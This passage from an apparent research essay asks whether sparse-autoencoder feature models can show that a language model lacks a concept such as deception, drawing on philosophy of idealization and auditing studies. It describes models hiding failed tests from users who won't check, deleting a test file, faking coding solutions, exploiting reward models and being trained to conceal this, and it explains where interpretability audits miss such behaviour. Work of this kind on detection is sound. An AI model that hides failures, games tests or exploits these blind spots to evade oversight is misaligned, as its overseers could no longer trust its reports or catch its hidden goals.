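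The closed-world assumption can also contradict what someone already knows. If a database states only that a flight goes to either Toronto or Montreal, neither destination can be proved, so the assumption treats both as false. Reiter shows that this can't happen in a consistent database whose entries are all Horn clauses, which contain at most one positive statement each. But auditors often have either-or knowledge. For example, the coding model hid failed tests only from some users, which showed that some variable in its activations differed, but not which one. An auditor who rules out every candidate variable because none has been confirmed contradicts that evidence.

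### A network that passes every test

The third premise, that a network could produce all the usual evidence and still have $Y$ in its omitted part, is the one most in need of an example. A very small coding assistant is enough. Its activation has two entries. The first, $a$, is 4 when the tests failed and 0 when they passed. The second is 0.5 or $-0.5$ with even odds on ordinary prompts, depending on the phrasing, and rises to 2 when the user promises to ship the code without looking at it. The SAE has one feature, "tests failed", which rebuilds the first entry exactly. The second entry ends up in the reconstruction error, so here $e$ is just a number. The network mentions a failure when $y$ is positive:

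$$y = \underbrace{(a - 2)}_{f(\text{features})} + \underbrace{\left(-6\,\text{ReLU}(e - 1)\right)}_{g(\text{error})}$$

- Tests failed, ordinary prompt: $a = 4$ and $e = \pm 0.5$, so $y = 2$ and the network mentions the failure.
- Tests passed, ordinary prompt: $a = 0$ and $e = \pm 0.5$, so $y = -2$ and it mentions no failure.
- Tests failed, user will ship the code unread: $a = 4$ and $e = 2$, so $y = 2 - 6 = -4$ and it hides the failure.

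Suppose the auditor has 10,000 ordinary prompts, and the tests failed in half of them. The first entry has a variance of 4 and the second 0.25, so the SAE explains $1 - 0.25/4.25$, or about 94%, of the variance. The feature model, which sets $e$ to zero, predicts every output correctly. Setting the feature to zero makes the network stop mentioning failures, and forcing it to 4 makes the network report failures that never happened. Deleting $e$ changes nothing on any of these prompts. The auditor can correctly explain all the reports by saying that the "tests failed" feature was active, but she would be wrong to add that nothing in this network makes it hide failures.

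Her tests were careful, but if one prompt in 100,000 contains the promise to ship the code without reading it, a random sample of 10,000 prompts will include no such prompt about 90% of the time.

A second network could be identical except that the 6 in the formula is a 0. It would have the same activations and outputs on all 10,000 prompts, and therefore the same SAE and scores, but it would never hide a failure. *Position*, which argues for stating interpretability claims in the language of causal inference, calls a set of hypotheses an equivalence class if the available interactions with a model can't distinguish them. Evidence can settle a question only if the answer is the same for every member of the class. Both networks are in the same class here, but only the first ever hides failures, so this evidence can't settle whether a network does.

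The class depends on what the auditor can do. *Position* gives the example of two iron filings, one magnetized, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. With the toy network, the auditor could write a prompt that pushes $e$ above 1, or look at the weights and notice the 6. Either would give direct evidence about the omitted part, which the completeness premise requires.

### What a merely possible mechanism can overturn

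The toy network is also a simplified model, but it doesn't have to resemble Claude or Gemma to show that a feature model can get perfect test scores and still miss something that matters. It doesn't show how often this happens in real networks.

Grüne-Yanoff argues that we learn from many scientific models in this way. His main example is the checkerboard model that the economist Thomas Schelling published in 1971. Schelling scattered two kinds of tokens over a board and moved any token if more than half of its neighbors were of the other kind, until no token needed to move. The tokens ended up in separate clusters. Before this, many people had believed that racist preferences were a necessary cause of segregated neighborhoods. The model gave them a reason to be less confident of this, because a mere preference for not being in the minority could produce the same pattern. Grüne-Yanoff says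 they learned from the model because it justified this change in confidence, even though it represented no actual city.

The tokens in Schelling's checkerboard model have no racist preferences, but it would be absurd to infer that the residents of a particular segregated city have none. Grüne-Yanoff says explicitly that such models don't justify beliefs about particular real things. Justifying those beliefs would require a model that represents the things well enough.

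A feature model with no deception feature can be useful in the same limited way. Suppose the auditor's colleague insists that a network could only have left out a failed test if it represented deception. The auditor builds a feature model that reproduces the omission using only features for brevity and for the user's original question, which proves her colleague wrong. She still doesn't know whether this network represents deception, since it may produce the omission in some other way, or may produce it the way her feature model does and also represent deception.

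Simplified models are quite useful for refuting claims that something is impossible or necessary. But most claims of absence in an audit are about one actual network, and for those the auditor needs to know what it means when the simplified model leaves something out.

### Omissions to repair later

Philosophers disagree about what justifies an idealization, and Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) finds little sign of convergence in thirty years of literature. Weisberg distinguishes Galilean idealization, which simplifies a problem to make it tractable; minimalist idealization, which keeps only the main causes of a phenomenon; and the use of several incompatible models side by side. A defender of feature models could appeal to any of these, so the argument has to hold up against each.

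The term "Galilean idealization" comes from the philosopher Ernan McMullin. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* summarizes his condition that scientists may use false assumptions to make a model tractable as long as they can, at least in principle, replace those assumptions as science progresses. For instance, a physicist can calculate the swing of a pendulum while ignoring air resistance, and later add a term for it.

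Interpretability researchers are in some ways better off than the physicist, because they can compute $e$ exactly for any activation by subtraction and add it back. But adding it back only restores the original network, whereas the physicist who adds air resistance gets a more accurate theory that she can still understand. Training larger dictionaries is closer to McMullin's kind of repair, because it turns some of the omitted part into features. Because feature models can be repaired this way, researchers have good reason to keep using them in the meantime. But they don't yet know what the repairs will reveal, so a claim of absence made today would depend on corrections that nobody has made.

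McMullin's condition may also be too strict. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, argue that philosophers have idealized the process of removing idealizations. They use examples from physics to describe at least three looser kinds of procedure, which can justify inferences from a model to the world without fully reversing its simplifications. This supports using feature models as explanations, since nobody expects a dictionary to leave no error. For claims of absence, it matters which simplification is corrected. Someone looking for a refusal feature could retrain the SAE on chat transcripts, which does produce such features. Doubling the size of a dictionary trained on general text might reduce $e$ by more and still not produce one.

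### Omissions that assert nothing

On some accounts, leaving something out of a model isn't a claim about the omitted thing. In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), the philosopher Mary Hesse compared gas molecules to billiard balls. She called the properties they share, such as moving and colliding, the positive analogy, and those on which they differ, such as color, the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of the properties for which nobody yet knows whether the comparison holds, and Hesse thought it was what made models useful for suggesting new predictions.

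If a dictionary has no deception feature, the network's possible representation of deception belongs to the neutral analogy in Hesse's account. The missing feature suggests that the network has no such representation, which the auditor can test. She would be wrong to move the representation straight to the negative analogy because the feature model has worked well elsewhere. Hesse's account doesn't specify how much successful testing would justify that move.

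Angela Potochnik's *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017) separates explanation from completeness even more thoroughly. Potochnik holds that idealizations are everywhere in science and that scientists make little effort to remove them. Scientists use idealizations to bring out a causal pattern that interests them, and may leave out a factor that influences the phenomenon because it isn't part of that pattern. On this view, a feature model can explain a behavior well even if something in $e$ also affects the behavior, so the auditor can't even infer from a good explanation that $e$ was irrelevant to the behavior.

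*Position* lists Potochnik's book among the precursors of pragmatic interpretability, a recent approach in which researchers judge tools by how well they perform on measurable tasks. The approach leaves open whether claims of absence are possible, but suggests treating them as another measurable task. A tool that explains behavior well might be bad at establishing absence, so researchers would have to measure the two abilities separately.

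Weisberg's third kind of idealization, the use of several incompatible models, may offer the auditor more. She could train three SAEs of different sizes and check whether all of them lack a deception feature. If the SAEs tended to miss different concepts, their agreement would be some evidence that the network lacks the feature. But if she trains all three on the same text with the same loss, they will probably miss many of the same concepts.

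### Omissions because something makes no difference

The defender's best case comes from Michael Strevens, who argues in *Depth* (2008) that an idealization includes a claim about what it distorts. The standard derivation of Boyle's law, that halving the volume of a gas at a fixed temperature doubles its pressure, assumes that molecules never collide with each other. Real molecules collide all the time. On Strevens's account, the assumption means that collisions make no difference to Boyle's law, since the law follows with or without them. A good idealized explanation therefore contains true claims about causes and a true claim about what is irrelevant.

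Applied to feature models, this would mean that setting $e$ to zero in an explanation of some behavior asserts that $e$ makes no difference to it. That is a claim of absence, in a sense, and the explanation really does support it. There is even a standard test. According to the view that *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes, biologists can justify leaving genetic drift out of a model of natural selection by checking that the model's predictions barely change when they put drift back. For a network, the equivalent is to run it with and without $e$. Let $B(\cdot)$ be whether the network shows the behavior when it continues from a given activation, and let $D$ be the set of activations that the researcher tests. If the test succeeds, then

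$$\text{for every } x \in D: \quad B(\text{SAE}(x) + e(x)) = B(\text{SAE}(x))$$

This is better evidence than most sciences can get, because the researcher can delete only the omitted part. She can conclude that $e$ as a whole was not needed for the behavior $B$ within $D$.

A factor that a simplified model omits can still matter to another behavior, or to the same behavior under other conditions. Collisions between molecules make no difference to Boyle's law, but they largely determine how fast a smell spreads. Without them, perfume molecules would cross a room in a fraction of a second. The derivation of Boyle's law also treats molecules as points that don't attract each other, which works well at low pressure but fails at high pressure, where some gases turn into liquids. Similarly, $e$ makes no difference to what the toy network reports on ordinary prompts, but it reverses the report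 when the user promises to ship the code unread.

*Depth* doesn't claim otherwise, since for Strevens a factor makes a difference or fails to only relative to what a scientist is explaining. Measures of how well an explanation fits a network have a similar limit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioral faithfulness, where the explanation and the network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation also matches the network's activations at each layer. Explanatory faithfulness is the better standard because it excludes explanations that get the right answer by the wrong method. But they define it over a stated distribution of inputs, so an explanation can be very faithful on ordinary prompts and still be wrong about a rare one.

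Even within $D$, the test can miss variables whose effects cancel out. Suppose $e$ contains one variable for "the user won't check", which lowers $y$ by 3, and another for "the user is a beginner", which raises it by 3. If the two always occur together in the test prompts, deleting $e$ leaves $y$ unchanged, even though the first variable pushed toward hiding failures. Researchers would have to delete the two separately to find this out, and they can't do that with variables they haven't identified. The test would also miss a variable that represents deception but has no effect on $B$.

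Strevens's approach also assumes that one can separate the parts of a model that explain from the parts that distort. Rice (2019), in *Models Don’t Decompose That Way*, objects that most accounts of modeling rely on this assumption and that real models typically don't satisfy it. The objection applies to SAEs too. Although an activation is by definition the exact sum of $\text{SAE}(x)$ and $e$, its effect need not be the sum of their separate effects. If we replace $g$ in the toy network with $-6\,\text{ReLU}(a + e - 5)$, the network behaves exactly as before in all three cases above, but producing the $-6$ now takes both a high $a$ and a high $e$. Neither the feature nor the error hides failures by itself. Because of shrinkage, $e$ can even contain part of the features that the SAE has found. Rice's objection is a bigger problem for the defender than for the critic, since it makes it harder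 to say that the omitted part did nothing. It also means that some positive explanations credit the features with effects they only have together with $e$.

Minimalist idealization is justified, much like Strevens's, on the grounds that the model keeps the main causes and drops the minor ones. It isn't obvious that an SAE does this, because training selects features for how well they reconstruct activations, regardless of how later layers use them. Leaving out a small direction that occasionally controls the output adds very little to the loss.

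### Claims about a behavior and claims about the whole network

Critics had accused the philosophers of neuroscience Carl Craver and David Kaplan of believing that more detail always improves an explanation of a mechanism. In *Are More Details Better?* (2020), Craver and Kaplan reply that only relevant details improve it. They call an explanation complete if it includes all and only the factors relevant to the phenomenon, which they state as a contrast, such as why a neuron fired rather than staying at rest.

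By this standard, a feature model can be complete in one respect and far from complete in others. A researcher needs only the "tests failed" feature to explain why the toy network mentioned a failure, rather than omitting it, on an ordinary prompt. A complete explanation of the network's reports on all possible prompts must also include $e$. The more behavior the phenomenon covers, the more parts the explanation must include, and for a claim about everything the network could do, the standard is nearly the same as the completeness premise. Craver and Kaplan explain what would make an explanation complete, but they don't give researchers a way to tell when they have reached that point, which is most of the difficulty for networks.

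Auditors should therefore state the behavior and the inputs that a claim of absence covers. An experiment can establish that the omitted part made no difference to whether the model reported failures on a given set of 10,000 prompts. If the auditor has also checked what the active features do, and none of them tracks deception, she can add that the reports on those prompts didn't depend on a representation of deception, provided that no effects cancelled out. The claim that the model has no representation of deception is broader, because it covers all inputs and includes representations that have no effect on the reports. Calling the feature model "faithful" or "94% complete" doesn't justify that broader claim.

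The narrower claim is sometimes enough. When Claude Mythos Preview deleted a test file during training, the auditors might have wanted to know whether anything outside their feature list had contributed to the deletion. They could test this for that single transcript by rerunning the model from the same point with $e$ set to zero. If it still deleted the file, the omitted part as a whole wasn't necessary for the deletion. If it did something else, the omitted part mattered in some way, and the auditors would have to find out how. The auditors couldn't tell from either result whether the model would delete another file on untested prompts.

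## What is in the part of the activations that features do not capture?

The reconstruction error usually accounts for a minority of the variation in a network's activations, but it can still contain something important. Variance measures only how much the activations change, and later layers can depend heavily on a very small change.

Suppose an activation has 1,000 dimensions. In 999 of them, the values have a variance of 1. The last dimension carries the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the user will check the model's work. Its value is 1.5 for yes and $-1.5$ for no, with even odds, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. That dimension has a variance of $1.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 2.5$, so its share of the total is

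$$\frac{2.5}{999 + 2.5} \approx 0.25\%$$

A later layer can read the answer by checking whether the value is positive. It makes a mistake only when the noise exceeds 1.5, or three standard deviations, in the wrong direction, which happens about 0.13% of the time. An SAE that rebuilt the other 999 dimensions perfectly and ignored this one would explain 99.75% of the variance. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance unexplained, as much as 140 variables of this size would contribute.

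The share is even smaller if the answer is rarely yes. With one yes in 1,000 tokens, the difference between the two answers contributes about 0.009 to the variance, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of the total. A later layer could still easily read the variable by using a threshold of 0.5, which would catch about 98% of the yeses and wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 of the noes.

This example assumes that the SAE drops exactly the dimension that matters. Finding out whether real SAEs do that requires examining their errors.

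### Half of the error is a linear function of the activation

In the most detailed study of this kind, *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested 329 SAEs that other teams had trained on three small open models: Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which have 2, 9 and 8 billion parameters. They ran the models on 300 passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, and skipped the first 200 tokens of each passage because SAEs rebuild those more easily. This left about 247,000 activations. They fitted their predictions on 150,000 of these and scored the predictions on the rest using $R^2$, the share of a quantity's variation that a prediction reproduces.

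They first found that a linear probe on the activation $x$ can roughly predict the size of the SAE's reconstruction error, $\lVert e \rVert^2$. The probe's $R^2$ was mostly between 70% and 95%, with lower scores in the first and last few layers, though their abstract gives the result as over 90%. Simpler predictors, such as the token or the length of the activation vector, did much worse except in the earliest layers.

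Next they looked for a matrix $B$ that predicts the whole error vector, so that $e \approx Bx$. This was harder, and $R^2$ ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the SAE. They summarize this range as about half.

Even half is surprising, because an SAE's encoder is nonlinear, and a fixed matrix should predict very little of the error if it consisted mostly of the encoder's mistakes. But if the SAE doesn't capture some directions at all, the matrix only has to copy whatever the activation contains along those directions. In the first section's worked example, no feature pointed along the third coordinate, so the third entry of the error always equaled the third coordinate of $x$. A matrix with a 1 in its bottom right corner and zeros elsewhere predicts that entry perfectly. Engels and colleagues conclude that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces, or sets of directions.

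Shrinkage can't fully explain why a matrix can predict part of the error from the real activations $x$. The rebuilt activations for Gemma 2 are about 10% shorter than the real ones, and a matrix could predict that part of the error by multiplying $x$ by 0.1. But if shrinkage were the only cause, the predicted error would point in the same direction as $x$, with a cosine similarity close to 1. The measured value was around 0.5.

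The prediction splits every activation into three parts:

$$x = \text{SAE}(x) + \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{n(x)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

Here $n(x)$ is what remains after subtracting the other two. In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, larger dictionaries had less linear error, but nonlinear error remained a roughly constant share of the variance as long as the number of active features stayed the same. This also held for individual tokens, and larger and smaller SAEs mostly reconstructed the same tokens poorly. These results fit an earlier finding by Leo Gao and colleagues, whose SAEs had less error as they grew, along a curve that flattened out above zero.

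If those trends continue beyond the available SAEs, no dictionary will be large enough to remove the nonlinear error, and some linear error will remain as well. At some other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as the dictionaries grew, though there were few SAEs to check this with. Letting more features be active at once also reduces the nonlinear error, but makes the description of each activation longer and harder to understand.

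### Missing features, dense structure and the SAE's own mistakes

Engels and colleagues suggest that the error has three ingredients:

$$e(x) = \text{missing features} + \text{dense structure} + \text{introduced error}$$

Missing features are ordinary directions that the dictionary lacks. Dense structure is anything in the activation that can't be described with a few directions, such as noise or features with a nonlinear form. Introduced error comes from the SAE's mistakes about features it does have, such as misjudging their strengths. One hypothesis is that the linear error consists mostly of missing features and dense structure, and the nonlinear error mostly of introduced error.

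Whether this is right matters a lot to an auditor, because missing features belong to the network and could include one for deception, while introduced error is a product of the SAE. If introduced error makes up most of the nonlinear error, the part that never goes away as dictionaries grow may hide much less of the network than its size suggests.

They tested the hypothesis first on artificial activations. They treated an SAE's output as a real activation, so that they knew which features it contained. Then they added noise either to this activation, to imitate dense structure, or to the SAE's reconstruction of it, to imitate introduced error. Their estimates of the two components had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the added noise. The method didn't work as expected when they built the activations from random vectors. It therefore depends on real features being arranged much like the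 ones an SAE learns, which nobody can check directly.

The tests on real errors gave similar results, but the differences were small. The size of the nonlinear error was harder to predict from the activation. Engels and colleagues also chose an SAE with about 16,000 features whose error was split almost evenly between linear and nonlinear, and trained a new SAE on each half. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error, and its features scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. So the nonlinear error is a little harder to describe with features, but an SAE still explained about 41% of its variance, which suggests that it isn't just noise.

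They also measured how each kind of error affects the model's cross-entropy loss, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting the next token. Replacing an activation with the SAE's reconstruction raises this loss. Adding either kind of error back to the reconstruction reversed part of the increase, roughly in proportion to the size of the error added. This shows that the network doesn't ignore the nonlinear error, but not whether that error contains hidden content. Adding back introduced error would also lower the loss, since it corrects the SAE's mistakes about features already on the list.

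Some of the error can be traced to earlier parts of the network. Engels and colleagues could predict up to about 10% of the total error from the outputs of SAEs trained on earlier components. Keeping the same dictionary but choosing the active features with a slower, more accurate method reduced the unexplained variance by only 3 to 5% and barely changed the nonlinear error.

One candidate for dense structure is a feature that needs more than one dimension. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two other small models, represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Mistral and a version of Llama use these circles to work out, for example, which day comes two days after Monday. But the researchers found the circles by grouping similar SAE features, so the SAEs had captured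 them, using many separate features to cover each circle. A concept that needs more than one dimension therefore doesn't have to end up in the error, although a search for a single feature that represents it could still fail.

There could also be features that are ordinary directions but that an SAE can't read. A linear probe for one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature, because the network packs more directions into the space than can all be perpendicular. These small contributions add up. A more powerful decoder can avoid the problem by searching for the sparsest combination of features that would produce the activation. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculated how much this matters. To store $m$ features of which at most $k$ are active at once, the number of dimensions $d$ has to grow roughly like

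$$d \sim k \log\frac{m}{k} \quad \text{(any decoder)}, \qquad d \gtrsim \frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k} \quad \text{(linear probes)}$$

With 100 active features, and ignoring constants, linear probes need about 20 times as many dimensions. Garg and colleagues show that adding a bias and an activation function doesn't help much, and an SAE's encoder is a linear map with those two additions. So a network could store features as directions that its SAE can't read accurately. Trained networks may not do this, because each later layer reads activations in much the same way as a probe, so features that only a more powerful decoder can read would also be harder for the network to use.

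Engels and colleagues did not look for deception or any other particular concept. Their results are averages over text from the Pile, most of which is unrelated to a model deceiving its users. Even if a matrix had predicted 99% of the error, a variable like the one in the 1,000-dimension example could be in the remaining 1%. A high $R^2$ does not identify the missing features, though it does suggest that a good part of the error is linear and that larger dictionaries could in principle capture some of it.

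### What SAEs fail to recover

Researchers can also start with a concept they know the network has and check whether the SAE captures it, as with the missing London boroughs. Templeton and colleagues also tested between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Elements mentioned often in the training text almost always had a feature, while rarely mentioned ones did not. In every category, a concept's chance of having its own feature passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of working features.

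The largest dictionary had 34 million features, but about 65% of them were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving around 12 million that were. A concept that appeared slightly less often than once in 12 million tokens had an even chance of getting its own feature, and rarer concepts had a lower chance. These results are from 2024, and developers have since trained other kinds of SAE, but the training still favors common concepts.

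A more direct test is to compare a probe on the real activations with a probe on the rebuilt ones. Google DeepMind's interpretability team did this in 2025 for harmful intent, meaning that the user is asking for help with something harmful. They trained their probes on activations from the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2, using 4,046 prompts. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a public set of instructions, and the harmful ones came from HarmBench, a set of dangerous requests. Some of the harmful prompts also contained a jailbreak, text meant to get the model to comply. The team then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, including jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

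A linear probe on the real activations detected harmful intent nearly perfectly, even on the new prompts. Probes on the reconstructed activations generally did slightly worse, so some of the information about harmful intent was in the reconstruction error, but most of it survived in the reconstruction.

The SAE's individual features did much worse, and even the best one couldn't match the linear probe on the real activations. Retraining the SAE on chat transcripts helped a good deal but did not close the gap. The improvement is consistent with the earlier finding that SAEs trained on general text mostly lack a good feature for refusal. Probes that could combine five or more features came close to the linear probe, but they adapted worse to new kinds of prompt, although the team had expected them to adapt better. An auditor who searched this SAE for a feature labeled "harmful intent" could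 easily have missed a property that was present in the activations and mostly preserved in the reconstruction.

The team took its results as a reason to work less on SAEs. In a discussion of the post, Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that probes limited to a few features don't test whether an SAE is complete. Even if an SAE split the activations perfectly into concepts people understand, with nothing missing, he argued, such probes might still generalize to new prompts no better than ordinary linear probes. Marks thought the experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which isn't a question about SAEs in particular.

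This seems right about the probes that used a few features. It doesn't apply to the comparison between real and rebuilt activations, which changes the probe's input and tests whether the SAE has thrown away useful information. Here it had thrown away only a little. The team also gave two possible explanations for the poor single features. The SAE may have failed to learn a concept that the model has, or the model may not treat harmful intent as a single concept. In the second case, even a complete list of the model's concepts would have no entry for harmful intent.

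### Known features and random ones

Nobody has the true list of a real network's features to compare a dictionary against. So in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from a list of 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. How often each feature was active ranged from about 6% of the examples to about 3 in a million. The researchers then trained four kinds of SAE and told each one how many features there were and how many were active, information that nobody has for a real model.

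All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, which allows only a fixed number of features to be active on each input, recovered 43%. When Korznikov and colleagues made every feature equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%. The other three still recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variance.

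An SAE can score well despite such poor recovery because, with the chosen frequencies, most of the variance comes from the most common features. The most frequent quarter of the features produces over 90% of the variance, while the rarer half produces about 0.7%, so an SAE could miss that entire half and its explained variance would fall by less than one percentage point. Real networks may have a different spread of frequencies, and their features are surely not random directions, so the recovery rates don't carry over to any real model. But they are a good reason not to treat explained variance as the share of the features an SAE has found.

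Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether fully trained SAEs do better than SAEs that have learned very little. As baselines, they trained SAEs with some random parts on activations from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. One version fixed the features' directions at random values, another fixed the encoder's weights at random values, and a third let the directions move but kept them fairly close to their random starting points. They report that the baselines scored 0.79 on explained variance and 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.85 and 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs. On sparse probing, where a classifier uses a few features to detect a concept, the baselines scored 0.69 and the trained SAEs 0.72. On causal editing, which tests whether changing features changes the output as intended, the baselines scored 0.73 and the trained SAEs 0.72.

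The baselines show that good scores on these tests aren't strong evidence that a dictionary has found the features the network uses. SAE features may still be better than random directions, because in the version with movable directions, each direction could turn by up to about 37 degrees, which is plenty of room to learn something in a space with more than 2,000 dimensions. The baselines also make the boundary between the features and the error look less natural. If two dictionaries with quite different directions can explain nearly the same share of the variance, then whether a concept ends up in the error may depend largely on which dictionary someone trained.

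Controlling the listed features doesn't guarantee control over the behavior. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) found in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* that suppressed behavior can return while the targeted features stay fixed.

### Would deception end up in the error?

According to Neel Nanda, a member of the DeepMind team, models seem to have some tidy, interpretable structure along with a long tail of odd rules of thumb, special cases and half-learned behavior. He guesses that important capabilities, including deception, belong to the tidy part, though he says he can't be sure. That would presumably make deception easier for an SAE to learn, but he also warns that SAEs often miss things.

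The guess is reasonable, and so is expecting SAEs to learn the concept. To deceive people in many different situations, a model would have to keep track of what they believe and what is true, which a collection of special cases probably couldn't do. Lying is also a common subject in ordinary text, so even an SAE trained on web pages has many examples to learn from. Templeton and colleagues found features related to lying and deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, including some for treacherous turns, in which an AI system cooperates until it is strong enough to stop.

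But an SAE may fail to learn even a tidy structure. A London borough is a tidy concept, yet many boroughs had no feature. If Engels and colleagues are right, much of the linear error consists of ordinary features missing from the dictionary. Nanda's guess concerns how the model represents deception, but whether that representation ends up in the error also depends on the SAE and its training text.

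The reason is in the training loss. Suppose a feature is active on a share $p$ of the tokens, with a typical strength of $s$, and points in a direction of its own. Adding it to the dictionary lowers the average squared error by roughly

$$p\,s^2$$

A feature that is 100 times rarer than another must therefore be 10 times stronger to lower the error by as much. The formula does not include how much the feature affects the model's behavior. Also, $p$ is the feature's frequency in the SAE's training text, which can be very different from its frequency when people use the model. For example, a feature that matters in one in ten coding sessions may be almost absent from a collection of web pages.

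This is a bigger problem for some kinds of deception than for others, because ordinary text contains many examples of someone in a story lying but few of a model misleading its user about test results. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet were a fairly extreme case, because their training text contained no conversations in the format Claude uses with people. Still, SAE features sometimes respond to things outside their training data. The same SAEs were trained only on text, but their Golden Gate Bridge feature was also active on pictures of the bridge. Similarly, a feature learned from stories about liars might become active when the model itself lies.

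In the party game that DeLeeuw and colleagues ran, the features with deception labels mostly stayed inactive while Gemma 2 lied. The DeepMind team also mentions work by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, in which probes built on SAE features detected deception less well than ordinary linear probes. This suggests that at least some information about deception is easy to read from the activations but is missing from the features or badly arranged among them. Neither result shows how much of this information is in the error.

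Rarity in the training data may not fully explain why features miss some concepts. The DeepMind team added the prompts they had used to train their harmful-intent probes to the SAE's training data, and this made no significant difference, although they could have missed a small benefit because their experiments were noisy. If the model has no single concept of harmful intent, more examples won't produce a single feature for it, and the same could be true of deception.

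So an auditor could still miss the deception even if Nanda is right about the model. Any large dictionary probably includes a feature for the general concept of lying. A variable that tracks whether the model is deceiving the user it is talking to seems more likely to be missing or spread over several features. If that variable is a linear feature missing from the dictionary, a probe could still find it in the activations, but training the probe would require labeled examples of the model deceiving someone.

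## How often do feature searches miss something known to be there?

Feature searches often miss targets known to be present, though the rate depends heavily on the target and on who is searching. Researchers measure this by training a known goal or behavior into a model, then checking whether auditors who don't know what it is can find it. This partly makes up for the shortage of labeled examples, because the researchers know the target is there.

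A fair test takes some preparation. The researchers have to check that the model really behaves as intended, since otherwise a failed search proves nothing. They usually also train it not to admit to the behavior, or the auditors could find it just by asking. The sensitivity of a search is then

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

A complete test includes some models with nothing planted in them, so that the researchers can count false alarms. High sensitivity alone isn't enough, because an auditor who flags every model would never miss anything planted.

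### One hidden objective, found by people and by agents

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Sam Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four human teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (2026) by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues. This result is encouraging, but a 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%, and all four teams were looking for the same objective.

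People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time, so Anthropic later gave them the same task. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the objective in 13% of runs, often failing because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. These figures may overstate the agents' ability, because Anthropic had also used this task to develop them.

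The interpretability tools and the data search were both key to winning. In one run, the tools led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by chatting with the model. The overall result doesn't show how often an SAE would have been enough by itself. It also depends on having the training data, which an outside auditor usually doesn't have.

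Anthropic tested another agent that only held conversations, running hundreds of them in parallel. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviors, but it produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to review.

### What an SAE adds across 56 models

AuditBench is a much larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or faking solutions to impossible coding problems by writing in the expected test answers. They planted each behavior in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it. They then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess, which makes 56 models. In an earlier summary of the project, Sheshadri and colleagues report that models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before this second stage,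 and that the stronger method cut this to about 2%.

The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made 10 guesses, and another language model judged whether any matched the planted behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times on each target model with each tool, or 896 times per tool.

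With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%, so the agent still missed the behavior in 42% of runs. That tool used a second model to write many varied pieces of text, which the target continued outside its usual chat format.

The SAE tool did less well. It ran the target on 50 generic prompts, took the 50 most active features for each token, and filtered out those that concerned only syntax or had little in common with the others. The agent then read the labels of the remaining features. Sheshadri and colleagues found that this helped little on any type of model. On average, the five tools that read or changed the model's internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On the models with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with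 these tools than with chat alone.

For one behavior, though, the SAE helped a lot. Some of the models expressed skepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. On one of the easier versions, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, because features related to AI governance helped it choose what to ask about. With other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15 runs on the same model.

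The searches failed for different reasons. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else, and none of the tools that use model internals helped the agent find this. The generic prompts never mentioned an Anthropic researcher, so any feature the model has for that situation was probably inactive. A bigger dictionary wouldn't have solved that. In the models that faked coding solutions, the SAE did find relevant features, such as one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent read the label and kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

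An audit can therefore fail at several stages. The prompts have to bring out the behavior, the dictionary has to contain a relevant feature with a usable label, and the auditor has to draw the right conclusion from it. If each of these three stages succeeds 80% of the time, given that the earlier ones did, then the whole search succeeds only about half the time:

$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \approx 0.51$$

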